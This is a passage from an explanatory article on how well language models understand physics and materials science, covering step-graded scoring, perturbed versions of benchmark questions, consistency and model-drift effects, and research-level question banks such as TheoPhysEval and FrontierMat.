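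Suppose a solver knows 100 methods and a typical advanced problem needs five of them. There are about 75 million ways to choose those five, so no collection of training problems could include an example of each. A model that succeeds across many such combinations must be choosing the methods somehow, rather than just looking up the whole problem.

But a new question may need only familiar physics. Tufino and colleagues acknowledge that their inventory covers standard textbook material and that practice with similar problems may have helped the models. Real problems also use far fewer than 75 million combinations, since certain methods usually go together. A person would need general principles to solve problems in ten fields, but a model can store many more examples than a person can, so its breadth is weaker evidence of understanding. Success in mathematics doesn't prove that a model understands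 physics either, because a physicist must also decide how to model a situation and what to assume.

The reply therefore counts against the idea that models recall whole solutions. But they may still be matching patterns in a subtler way, by assembling familiar pieces that they choose using cues that are usually reliable. A model that worked this way would do well on most new problems and fail on those where the usual cue is misleading.

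### What the mistakes suggest

Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, found such failures when they marked models' solutions to university physics problems. In one problem, a particle with a mass of 10 GeV/c² moves at 80% of the speed of light and decays into two photons, one going forward and one backward. In the particle's own frame each photon has an energy of 5 GeV. To find the energies in the laboratory, the solver needs the inverse Lorentz transformation,

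E = γ(E′ + vp′),

where E′ and p′ are a photon's energy and momentum in the particle's frame, v is the particle's speed, and γ is 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or 5/3. The forward photon gets 15 GeV and the backward one 1.67 GeV. Early models in the study consistently used the standard transformation, which has a minus sign and converts from the laboratory to the moving frame.

Donaldson and colleagues suggest that this happened because the standard form is far more common in physics texts. That is plausible, but students also confuse the two forms, and nobody checked the training data. Checking only the final answer could also miss the mistake. The wrong sign just swaps the two energies, giving the forward photon 1.67 GeV and the backward one 15 GeV, so a grader that asked for both values without asking which photon had which energy would have accepted the answer.

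In another problem, a diagram shows a horizontal force pushing on a 25-kilogram box on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes misread the diagram and used a force parallel to the slope, the more usual arrangement. With the 40° slope and the friction given, the smallest force that keeps the box from sliding is 134 newtons if it acts horizontally and 120 newtons if it acts along the slope.

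A third problem asked which way current flows in a wire loop that moves away from a straight wire. Almost every model up to early 2025 scored 10 marks out of 11, losing only the mark for the direction. Random guesses would have been right half the time, so the models were biased toward the wrong answer. By late 2025, the best models scored between 96% and 100% in every subject on a shorter set of questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 got full marks in classical mechanics, which included the photon problem. The best models sometimes got the direction of the current right, but not reliably.

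Qiu and colleagues looked for the first mistake in seven models' solutions to 50 PHYBench problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 9% of first mistakes came from misunderstanding the physical setup and 5% from manipulating equations. About 86% came from introducing a new equation that was wrong, such as one that assumed angular momentum was conserved when magnetic forces were exerting a torque. A solver that handles algebra well but misjudges which law applies fits the pattern-matching prediction. But there is no such breakdown for the students who took the test, and most people may also go wrong in choosing the law.

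#### The questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing

Ansari and colleagues examined 45 of the questions left after the Yale audit, about one in ten, on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts. They describe three recurring failures.

Sometimes the model answers a related question instead of the one it was given. One problem involves vacuum diagrams, which physicists use to organize calculations in quantum field theory. The task is to add the diagrams' symmetry factors, which are 48, 16 and 128, so the answer is 192. All four attempts found the factors but added their reciprocals, which gives about 0.09. Physicists would normally want that sum, because they divide each diagram by its symmetry factor. In a problem about sodium light, all four attempts used a wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded.

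The model also overlooks cases that the question allows. It accepted a claim that a certain system is superconducting, although the question allowed for electrons that cannot hop between sites, in which case the system can't carry a supercurrent. In a CritPt challenge, it left out the complex phase of some parameters, and in one attempt it assumed they were real.

The third failure is applying a valid result outside its scope, as the model did in a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight. The usual argument is that an explosion does not change the motion of the center of mass, so the fragments' average landing point is where the intact projectile would have landed. This holds if the fragments land at the same time. Otherwise, the first stops when it hits the ground while the other keeps going. Suppose a shell at a height of 20 meters, moving horizontally at 100 m/s, splits into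 equal halves, one thrown upward and one downward at 15 m/s. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the lower half lands after one second and the upper half after four, at distances of 100 and 400 meters. Their midpoint is 250 meters, but the intact shell would have landed at 200.

In each case the model did what would be right in the more usual version of the problem. That fits the subtler kind of pattern matching, and the repetition makes a random slip unlikely. But people misread exam questions in the same ways, and Ansari and colleagues don't report how many of the 45 misses are of each type. Nineteen of them come from Humanity's Last Exam, which includes only questions that earlier models had failed, and that selection may favor questions with traps. The model solved most of the remaining questions reliably, so these failures show where its competence is weak, but not that it has none.

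### Whether correct steps are better evidence

Grading the derivation as well as the answer should reveal more about how a model solves problems. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, represent each reference solution as a dependency graph, in which arrows run from each formula to the formulas derived from it. For the bullet and the block, with masses m and M, the graph might contain five formulas:

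1. mv = (m + M)V, the conservation of momentum in the collision
2. V = mv/(m + M), which follows from 1
3. ½(m + M)V² = (m + M)gh, the conservation of energy in the swing
4. h = V²/(2g), which follows from 3
5. h = [mv/(m + M)]²/(2g), which follows from 2 and 4

A program finds which of these formulas appear in the response in some equivalent form. It also gives credit for everything they depend on, whether or not the solver wrote it down. If K is the set of matched formulas, Anc(K) the set of their prerequisites and F the full set, the score is

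S = |K ∪ Anc(K)| / |F|.

A solver who writes only formula 4 and then makes a mistake gets credit for formulas 3 and 4, or 40%. Crediting only the written formula would give 20%. Crediting every formula up to formula 4 would give 80%, including marks for a momentum equation the solver may never have thought of. A solver who uses conservation of energy throughout matches none of the five formulas and scores zero.

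This rule is a sensible way to give partial credit, but it can't distinguish understanding from recall. A response that contains only formula 5 scores 100%, because the rule gives credit for a formula's prerequisites along with the formula itself. That is reasonable if the solver derived the formula, but a model could have remembered it. The graph also describes only one solution, so a solver who takes a different valid route and makes a mistake at the end may match very little of it.

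Xu and colleagues avoid the second problem in PhysElite by having language models split each response into its own steps and mark each step as right, partly right or wrong. All 18 models scored higher on steps than on answers, which is almost inevitable because one wrong step is enough to make an answer wrong. The choice of measure can also change how models rank. Grok-4.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 on answers, 33.7% to 28.1%, but trailed it on steps, 47.6% to 49.6%.

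Marking steps also gives the grader more chances to be wrong. When Donaldson and colleagues had models mark GPT-4o's solutions, the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, still differed from the human marker by 7.6 percentage points on average. On handwritten work, models marked perfect solutions almost exactly as people did but were much less accurate on the flawed solutions that step grading is meant for.

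Correct steps are still better evidence of understanding than a correct answer alone, because they make a lucky guess unlikely. Checking the steps also exposes right answers that rest on bad physics. Tufino and colleagues found one such answer from GPT-5.2. The model reasoned that water in a sliding container would tilt more steeply than the slope beneath it, which is impossible, and then picked the right option because it had misread the picture. But a model may not have reached its answer by the steps it writes, and if a solution has been published, the model could have copied the steps as well as the answer.

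A derivation is better evidence of understanding when the solver has to adapt it. If the bullet passes through the block and comes out at half its speed, formula 1 no longer holds, but a solver who had only copied the derivation would still answer 11 centimeters. Getting the right answer, about 3 centimeters, requires recognizing that the block now gets only half the bullet's momentum.

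## Changing the question to see whether the answer survives

Changing the problem so that the bullet passes through the block exposes a solver who has only copied the derivation. Researchers can test a whole question bank the same way, by altering its questions and asking them again. They call such a controlled change a perturbation.

Rewording a question, converting it to equivalent units, translating it, or adding an irrelevant fact should leave the answer the same, while new numbers or a new condition should change it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses one change of each kind on school mathematics problems. When a single number changes, a model that relies on memory may repeat the old answer, while one that reasons should adapt. When only the wording changes, the old answer is still right, so a model that recognizes the problem can answer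 correctly from memory.

### A steel bar between two walls

Suppose a bank contains this question. A stout steel bar 1 meter long just fits between two rigid walls. Its Young's modulus E is 200 GPa, its coefficient of thermal expansion α is 12 × 10⁻⁶ per °C, and it yields at 250 MPa without hardening. What is the compressive stress in the bar after it warms by 50 °C?

A free bar would lengthen by the fraction α × ΔT, where ΔT is the rise in temperature. The walls prevent this, so they compress the bar by the same fraction, and the stress is

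σ = EαΔT = 200,000 × 12 × 10⁻⁶ × 50 = 120 MPa.

The table shows what three solvers would answer, in megapascals. One remembers the number 120, another remembers the formula, and the third works from the physics.

| Version of the question | Remembers the answer | Remembers the formula | Works from the physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| New wording, plus the color of the walls | 120 | 120 | 120 |
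| Warms by 30 °C | 120 | 72 | 72 |
| Warms by 50 °C, with a gap of 0.5 mm at one end | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| Warms by 150 °C | 120 | 360 | 250 |

In the version with the gap, the bar would lengthen by 0.6 mm if it were free. The first 0.5 mm closes the gap, so the walls prevent only the remaining 0.1 mm, which gives a stress of 20 MPa. In the last row, the formula gives a stress above the yield strength, so the bar deforms permanently and the stress stays at 250 MPa.

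Changing the numbers in a question modestly detects only models that have memorized the answer. To detect a model that has memorized the formula, the question needs a new condition or a number large enough to make the formula invalid. *EngTrace* (2025) uses a program to generate engineering problems from templates, and the values it draws can change the physical regime and therefore which equation applies.

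The wrong answers are worth recording too, because a percentage score treats all errors as the same. If a model answers 120 MPa for a rise of 30 °C, it is probably repeating a memorized answer to the original question. If it answers 7.2 MPa, it has probably misplaced a decimal point.

### New numbers

Researchers first altered test questions this way in mathematics. As *LPDS* (2026) describes, GSM-Symbolic turned 100 school problems from GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers. In physics, *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) took 100 problems from sources such as textbooks and exam papers and used a program to make three versions of each with new numbers. It tested fifteen models, whose answers had to be within 1% of the reference value. A model got credit for a problem in its altered form only if it solved every version. These are the results for six of the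 models.

| Model | Original problem | Every altered version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79% | 51% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 75% | 53% | 22 |
| o3-mini | 75% | 55% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 39% | 20 |
| Qwen-Max | 54% | 28% | 26 |

The average drop across all 15 models was 22.5 points. Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on superficial pattern matching, but the scoring rule alone could produce a drop of this size. If o3 had an independent 79% chance on every version of every problem, it would solve three versions in a row 49% of the time, and its actual score was 51%. At the other extreme, if o3 always solved certain problems and never solved the rest, the rule would cause no drop at all. The rule's actual effect lies between these extremes, but the published scores don't show where. A fairer comparison would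 be to ask each original problem three times and give credit only if all three answers were right.

Newer models cope well with new numbers in atmospheric science, a field close to physics. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 436 atmospheric science problems from 13 textbooks. They made five versions of each of 346 problems with new numbers, and reworded all 436 problems five times. They then had nine general-purpose models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning, write short programs to calculate the answers. Scores ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. No model's score changed significantly on the altered problems, and the ranking hardly changed.

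This is good evidence that the models were not repeating textbook answers, although a model that had memorized every formula in the 13 textbooks would also pass. The programs also did the arithmetic, where unfamiliar numbers are most likely to cause errors, so the result may not hold for a model that works without tools.

The strong models struggled with the kind of change in the bar's fourth row. When a changed condition made a familiar method invalid, they often used the standard solution anyway. Ansari and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures, such as on the exploding projectile problem. These results suggest that changing a problem's conditions now reveals more about leading models than changing its numbers.

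### New wording and irrelevant facts

In *Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 113 multiple-choice questions that University of Toronto faculty had written for a first-year materials course. The team altered the questions in five ways: converting units, reordering sentences, replacing technical terms with synonyms, adding unrelated text, and adding superfluous numerical facts about materials.

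On easy questions, GPT-3.5's score fell most when superfluous facts were added. GPT-4o stayed above 80% on these questions under every change except converted units, but its scores fell on medium and hard ones, mainly when the team reordered sentences, converted units or added superfluous facts. Unrelated text seemed to improve its scores on medium and hard questions, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have encouraged deeper reasoning. But there were only 40 medium and 34 hard questions, so each is worth about 3 percentage points and a small improvement may be chance.

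The same study tested LLM-Prop, a small specialized model that estimates a crystal's band gap from a written description. The band gap, measured in electronvolts (eV), is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. LLM-Prop's average error was 0.286 eV on the original descriptions and 0.287 eV with unrelated text added. Reordering the sentences raised the error to 0.323 eV. Adding one sentence from another material's description raised it to 0.398 eV, 39% higher than on the original descriptions.

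That last figure is weak evidence of fragility, because a description that contains a sentence about a different crystal is partly false. A human expert who trusted it would also make worse estimates, so this change isn't clearly one that should leave the answer the same.

Rewording questions seems to have little effect on more recent models' scores. Besides the atmospheric results, a test of 275 problems from *EngTrace* found that paraphrasing changed the scores of nine of eleven models by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the eleven changes was statistically significant.

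A model can give the same answer to every version of a question and still be wrong. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) asks for the force that keeps a 2-kilogram object moving at 3 m/s around a circle with a radius of 1 meter. The answer is mv²/r, or 18 newtons. Four versions of the question mention different temperatures for the track's outer wall, which have no effect on the force. A Qwen model answered 6 newtons every time, the result of not squaring the speed. A test that recorded only these answers would have missed an effect of the temperature. The probability the model assigned to the right answer dropped when the wall was at 18 °C, the only one of the four temperatures that matched the correct force numerically.

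### The same problems in Estonian and English

Translating a problem should not change its answer either. Yang gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 59 Estonian Physics Olympiad problems in the original Estonian and in the organizers' official English translation. The model solved 18 in Estonian (30.5%) and 8 in English (13.6%).

| | Right in Estonian | Wrong in Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 5 | 3 |
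| Wrong in English | 13 | 38 |

Of the 16 problems with different results, 13 favor Estonian. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. Yang's 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 5 to 29 points, so it is fairly certain that the gap favors Estonian, but its size remains uncertain.

Yang attributes the gap to changes introduced by translation, such as shifts in idiom and notation. Memorization could also explain it, since the Estonian problems and their solutions have long been public and the originals may have appeared in Claude's training data more often than the translations. Testers could separate the two explanations by changing the numbers in both versions. The gap should then disappear if it came from memorized answers and remain if it came from poor translation.

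Yang tested only this model and expects the gap to reverse for models that know little Estonian. Even so, a low score on a bank with translated questions may partly measure the translation.

### Familiar diagrams with new labels

Materials scientists use phase diagrams to look up which solid and liquid phases an alloy contains at a given composition and temperature. A question about a well-known alloy may not test whether a model can read the diagram, because the model may have memorized the values. In *MaterialFigBENCH*, Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by redrawing textbook figures and replacing the names of most materials with invented ones, so a diagram of copper and silver became one of metals MA and MB. The bank has 137 problems, and the best of seven ChatGPT versions, ChatGPT-5-thinking, scored 55.5%.

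Replacing carbon with a hypothetical element X failed to disguise a problem about steel. The problem describes 2.5 kilograms of an iron alloy that contains 0.65% X by weight and cools to below 727 °C. It asks how much of the alloy becomes pearlite, a layered structure, and how much of another phase forms first. Every ChatGPT version inferred that X was carbon and answered correctly without using the figure. The temperature no doubt helped, since pearlite forms in steel at 727 °C.

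The figure is supposed to supply two compositions, 0.76% for pearlite and 0.022% for ferrite, the phase that forms first. The share of pearlite is then

(0.65 − 0.022) / (0.76 − 0.022) = 0.85,

or about 2.13 kilograms. The models remembered both values. Recognizing steel is a sign of knowledge, and a metallurgist would do it too. But the right answer shows nothing about whether the model can read a phase diagram.

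Yoshitake and colleagues also tested figures with slightly different printed values, such as 0.77% and 0.0218%. The models used the new values, so they don't simply ignore a figure in favor of memory. This would be hard to see from an ordinary score, because the new values change the answer to the pearlite problem only from 2.13 to 2.10 kilograms, and a grader with a 5% tolerance would accept either. A figure that put pearlite at 1.0% would be a better test, because a model that read the figure would answer about 1.6 kilograms, while one that relied on remembered values for steel would answer 2.1.

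Reading a printed number is also easier than reading a curve. No model solved a problem that required measuring distances on the copper–silver diagram, although the models seemed to know that diagram well. All of them failed a question about silicon but solved the corresponding question about germanium from the same graph. Yoshitake and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized facts about particular materials, though the silicon curve may be harder to read. Some answers were marked wrong because the grading was strict. The expert grader rejected 58 kilonewtons for a load of 57,915 newtons because the answer had only two significant digits.

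### Other reasons for a drop

An altered question may be harder than the original. The bar with a gap needs an extra step, so even a solver who understands thermal stress will make more mistakes on it. Testers can measure the added difficulty by giving both versions to students, or by writing new problems that need the same number of steps and comparing the model's scores on them.

The altered question may also be faulty. If a program changed the bar's temperature rise to 150 °C and recalculated the answer with σ = EαΔT, the new key would be 360 MPa, and the grader would reject the right answer of 250 MPa. *EngTrace* guards against this by drawing new values until the situation is physically valid. Such faults may have affected ABench-Physics. On its 400 harder problems, whose numbers stay fixed, o3 scored 38% and the much smaller Qwen3-30B scored 20%. On the altered problems they scored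 51% and 54%, and no model scored above 55%. Faulty versions would cap every model's score at the same level, though this pattern could have other causes.

Ran and colleagues measured how much faulty answer keys can exaggerate the drop in scores when answer options are removed. They gave models 670 problems from an older atmospheric bank, with and without options. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without them. The problems came from 67 templates, and an audit found faults in 19 of the keys. Removing the affected problems raised models' scores by 6 to 18 points without options but by only 2 to 6 points with them, because a model whose own result disagreed with a faulty key could often get the mark by picking the nearest option. After the team also allowed for guessing, a gap of 12 to 27 points remained, so most of the drop was real.

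Careless reading is another possible cause. A model may be able to explain that a gap relieves the stress in a heated bar and still overlook the half-sentence that mentions the gap. A tester can check by asking the model to list the conditions before it solves the problem. If its answers improve, it had been overlooking conditions. Careless reading doesn't explain every failure, because Ran and colleagues found that strong models sometimes used the usual method even when the problem explicitly told them not to. An engineer would get the same wrong stress either way, but a better prompt can sometimes prevent careless reading.

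Strong models may score just as well on the changed questions, and what this means depends on the change. A model that handles new numbers isn't repeating stored answers, so the paraphrased leakage found in training data is less worrying for that bank, but the model may still be applying a stored method. Answering correctly under a range of changed conditions is much better evidence of understanding, though this evidence weakens once a bank's templates are public, since developers can generate thousands of variations and train on them.

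### Solving one version and solving every version

ABench-Physics gave credit for a problem only if a model solved every version of it. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, mainly tests this kind of consistency, using tasks that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family consists of an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

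A lenient score counts a family if the model succeeds at least once, while a strict score requires it to succeed every time. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all had lenient scores of 100%. Their strict scores averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 92.4%. The gap between lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent model to 80.1 points for the least.

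These gaps don't prove that the variations confused the models. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time and makes errors at random will get four prompts in a row right only 89% of the time, even if all four are identical. Comparing results from one prompt asked four times with results from four different prompts would show how much the variations add to the failure rate.

Models don't always make mistakes at random. Yoshitake and colleagues gave each MaterialFigBENCH problem to three GPT models eight or ten times, and the models tended to solve a given problem either nearly every time or hardly ever. If the same is true of ABench-Physics, more of the 22.5-point drop is due to the new numbers and less to the scoring rule.

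The strict score also doesn't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to a person. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text.

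Which score matters depends on how the model is used. A student who checks each answer against a textbook can work with a model that is right 97% of the time. A laboratory that lets a model read hundreds of micrographs unsupervised needs to know how often the model completes a whole series without a mistake.

### The same question months later

A score can also change when the question stays the same. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 25 models on four tasks: estimating band gaps, estimating dielectric constants, assigning compounds to one of seven crystal systems, and completing facts from the materials literature. Over the 18 months to December 2025, they also repeatedly gave four GPT models the same band-gap questions with the same instructions. The table shows each model's average error and the largest deviation from that average.

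| Model | Average error (eV) | Largest departure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

The 43% departure happened because OpenAI changed the model behind the name GPT-4o on November 20, 2024. The size of the errors shifted within a day of the change. The smaller departures may reflect unannounced updates or ordinary randomness, but outsiders can't tell which without access to the model itself.

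Asking a model several times on the same day gives little protection. Venugopal and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied with the response entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the ten responses that gave answer i. If all ten are the same, H is zero. On the two numerical tasks, models without extra training often had low entropy and large errors, so they kept giving much the same wrong number. Fine-tuning reduced the errors but did not reliably make the answers more consistent.

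Fine-tuning also raised the best score on completing facts from the literature from about 5% to 68%. The fine-tuned model did better on questions whose correct answers had appeared more often as answers in its training examples. Venugopal and colleagues conclude that it had learned which terms occur together but not why a material has a given property. A perturbation test could check this with questions about materials that are rare in the training examples but whose properties follow from the same physics.

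The models in this study are now old, but results are still hard to repeat for any model available only through a company's servers. Venugopal and colleagues advise researchers to report the exact model version and the date of each test, and to consider models with downloadable weights when results must stay the same for years. Perturbation tests need the same care. If a team scored the original questions in October 2024 and the altered ones that December, both under the name GPT-4o, it could mistake the effect of OpenAI's update for an effect of the new wording. Asking the original and altered questions on the same day, in random order, avoids this.

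## Solving set problems and doing research

Somebody has already chosen, worded and answered every question in a bank, but researchers have to choose their own questions and often can't find the answers by reasoning alone. Suppose a company's welded steel brackets keep cracking. An engineer who investigates may face three different tasks.

- Computing an answer that the question determines. The load on a bracket and its dimensions fix the stress in it, so anyone who applies the mechanics correctly gets the same number.
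- Predicting what an experiment will find. How long a new weld lasts depends partly on tiny flaws that no description lists in full, so even a well-reasoned forecast can be wrong.
- Choosing what to study. The engineer could test the welding method, the alloy or the shape of the bracket, or could ask why the load is so high in the first place.

A tester can write an answer key for a computation immediately, and for a prediction once somebody has done the experiment, but there is no answer key for choosing a research topic. Two question banks from October 2026 contain research-level questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval, which tests computation, and 54% on FrontierMat, which mainly tests prediction.

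### Calculations from current physics research

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and unavailable in print or online. Some contributors supplied unpublished calculations from their notes. More often, they changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers so that the published answer no longer applied. Supervisors often set new graduate students this kind of exercise. The team did not filter out problems that AI could solve, so the set of 50 is not limited to models' failures.

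One problem is to calculate the Page time of a certain black hole, which is roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A published paper did the calculation in five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem is set in four dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Two weaker models found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

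Each agent worked through the problems twice, once with web search and once without. It could run code both times.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 49 correct answers cost about $116, or just over $2 per problem. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and some of the problems are closely related. For example, three are the same kind of question about systems of 12, 13 and 14 nodes. GLM-5.3 did worse with web access mainly because it made an early sign error in that run, which spread through a set of linked problems.

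At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues took these back to the experts who had contributed them, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right every time. But as in the audit of HLE-Physics, a mistake that the expert and the model shared would have gone unnoticed. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which may have exposed answers to AI companies. These weaknesses could account for a few points, but probably not for most of the 98%.

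The small difference between the two columns suggests that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. One problem uses notation that a person could not understand without reading a particular paper, yet Astra and Opus 5.5 both solved it without web access. A model might rederive a formula it hadn't memorized, but it couldn't work out someone else's notation that way. The calculations are just as useful when a model relies on memorized papers, since a physicist would look up the same formulas.

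With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. Agents were given a curve and had to find a differential equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues say the solution depends on a loose reading of the question's terms, but they kept the problem because researchers also have to find the law behind imprecise data. A single problem with debatable wording is weak evidence, but this one most resembled discovering something.

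#### What these problems leave out

Chandra and colleagues say that their problems use a known technique to extend an existing result. They point out that a physicist must first construct a theory, decide which questions to ask of it, and turn those questions into calculations. A problem with a checkable answer appears only late in that process. If that problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is just as interesting. In the team's experience, current agents are poor at making this switch. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents concentrate on details that physicists find dull.

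The team acknowledges that these are impressions from its own work and conversations, not measurements. The impressions are still worth taking seriously because the team had just watched the agents solve nearly everything else they were given.

### Predicting what an experiment found

Chen and colleagues drew FrontierMat's 330 problems from published experiments and from the work of 13 research groups, four of them in industry or national laboratories. In a typical problem, the writers describe a study and some of its measurements, then ask about a result they have held back. The models had no tools and no access to the papers.

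One problem concerns carbon-fiber composites braided from yarns that run in four to seven directions. It gives these compressive strengths, in megapascals, at two braiding angles.

| Yarn directions | Strength at 20° | Strength at 40° |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 447 | 220 |
| Five | 507 | 290 |
| Six | 496 | withheld |
| Seven | 313 | 226 |

The solver must choose among 190, 250, 330 and 420 MPa for the missing value. The two lower options are paired with the claim that the five-direction braid is the strongest at 40°, and the two higher ones with the claim that the six-direction braid is. A sensible solver might notice that the six-direction braid had 98% of the five-direction braid's strength at 20°. The same ratio at 40° gives 284 MPa, which is closer to 250 than to 330 and still makes the five-direction braid stronger. The measured strength was 328 MPa. In the published example, one model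 answered 250, and I expect many engineers would too.

In another problem, part of the answer depends on a margin smaller than the experimental scatter. The solver has to decide whether it is true that a composite's strength was within 10 MPa of 223.1 MPa. The measured value was 214.2 MPa, which is inside that range by 1.1 MPa, while the strengths of the related composites vary by 10 to 18 MPa. A repeat of the experiment could easily have made the statement false. Astra left the statement out of its answer on the grounds that judging it required the withheld measurement, and lost half the mark.

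The information given determines some of the answers. One problem gives a damaged laminate's failure load as 59.20 kilonewtons before damp aging and 42.91 after, so the solver only has to calculate that 72.5% of the load remains. Chen and colleagues do not report separate scores for calculations and forecasts, so the 53.7% score covers both.

The bank also has no human baseline. Experts reviewed every problem, but they could see the answer and an explanation of each option. Their approval is good evidence that the problems are relevant to their work, but only weak evidence that they could have answered them, because a result often looks predictable once you know it. Without scores from experts who haven't seen the answers, nobody can tell whether 53.7% is poor or close to the best that anyone could do.

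#### What the scoring rule does to the scores

All the problems are multiple choice, but 232 of the 330 have more than one right option. A response gets 1 point for exactly the right set, half a point for some of the right options and no wrong ones, and nothing if it includes any wrong option. If the answer is A and B, then "A" earns half a point and "A, B, D" earns nothing.

This rule favors caution. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to A and C being right, 0 to D, and p to B. Including B earns an average of p points. Leaving it out earns a full point if B is wrong and half a point if B is right, for an average of 1 − p/2. Including B raises the average score only if p is above two-thirds. The published prompts call for every correct statement without mentioning the penalty, so a model that lists every statement it rates as probably true will lose points.

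The effect on scores is large. These problems have 2.33 correct options on average, and the published examples offer four or six options. Picking a single letter at random would therefore score between 19% and 29%. The original Qwen model scored 16.1% on them, yet its overall score of 36.7% implies that this fairly small model got about 85% of the single-answer problems right. Even if Astra got every single-answer problem right, it would have averaged about 34% on the others.

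Chen and colleagues emphasize that 83% of the general-purpose models' wrong responses to multi-answer problems included an outcome that the study did not report. This is weaker evidence that the models select too many options than it seems, because if two of four options are right, 12 of the 14 possible wrong answers (86%) include a wrong option. Better evidence is that 49% of the wrong responses contained every right option plus at least one wrong one, compared with 21% of random wrong answers in the same example. Astra was more cautious than the other general-purpose models and more often left out a right option.

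The bank also labels problems by scale. A cross-scale problem requires a link between levels, such as from the arrangement of yarns to the strength of a finished part. Astra scored 66.3% on these and 45.5% on the rest, but this does not show that linking scales is easy, because cross-scale problems more often have a single answer and include every problem from the 13 research groups. When Chen and colleagues excluded those groups' problems and compared problems with the same answer format, the five general-purpose models averaged 8.7 points lower on the cross-scale ones. A deficit that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the comparison does not match the problems by subject, and most of the electrical problems, which were especially hard, are cross-scale.

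#### The team's own model

The Qwen model that Chen and colleagues adapted has the highest score on FrontierMat, 55.4%. Four of the paper's five lead authors list a company, Shanghai Mataria Technology, as an affiliation. A team that develops a specialized model has an interest in a bank on which general models do badly, which is a reason for others to repeat the comparison. That interest doesn't show that the bank is flawed, and the team finalized the questions and answers before testing any model.

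The lead over Astra is 1.7 points, well within sampling error. The adapted model also trained on about two million papers, mostly about composites, the most common materials in the bank. Chen and colleagues kept the bank's problems and answers out of the training data, but they do not report removing the papers behind the problems. Both the adapted model and the general-purpose models may therefore have trained on some of the results they had to predict.

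Some of the improvement probably comes from better test-taking. The training included about 3,400 practice items written to match test formats, and the adapted model rarely chose a wrong option along with all the correct ones. It gained 22 points on multi-answer problems but only about 10 on single-answer ones. Its gains on two question banks written by other teams suggest it also learned some materials science.

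### How one model can score 98% and 54%

Astra's two scores come from different tasks under different conditions. In TheoPhysEval, the problem and the known laws of physics determine the answer, and Astra could search the web, run code and check its work. In FrontierMat, it had no tools, the marking was strict, and the facts supplied sometimes fit several outcomes. A model could be excellent at physics and still fail to guess that a six-direction braid would outperform a five-direction one.

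We can't tell from these two banks how much of the gap is due to the task. A bank called MatScope allows a better comparison because the same models do both calculations and predictions under the same conditions. In *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, without tools, on 200 tasks about alloys. The models scored between 92% and 99% when a question supplied all the inputs for a calculation, but between 23% and 31% when they had to predict a measurement for a particular alloy and treatment. They met all the requirements of a task only 13.5% to 19.0% of the time.

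The models' predictions were often reasonable but imprecise. One task was to predict how much of an alloy had recrystallized, or formed new, undeformed grains, after it was rolled to 80% deformation and heated at 750 °C for five minutes. The measured value was 57.8%. Astra predicted 50%, Claude Fable 5.1 predicted 80% and GPT-6 Sol predicted 25%. Across 75 comparable measurements, a typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. That may be accurate enough to decide whether an experiment is worth doing, but it's too imprecise to choose between two similar heat treatments.

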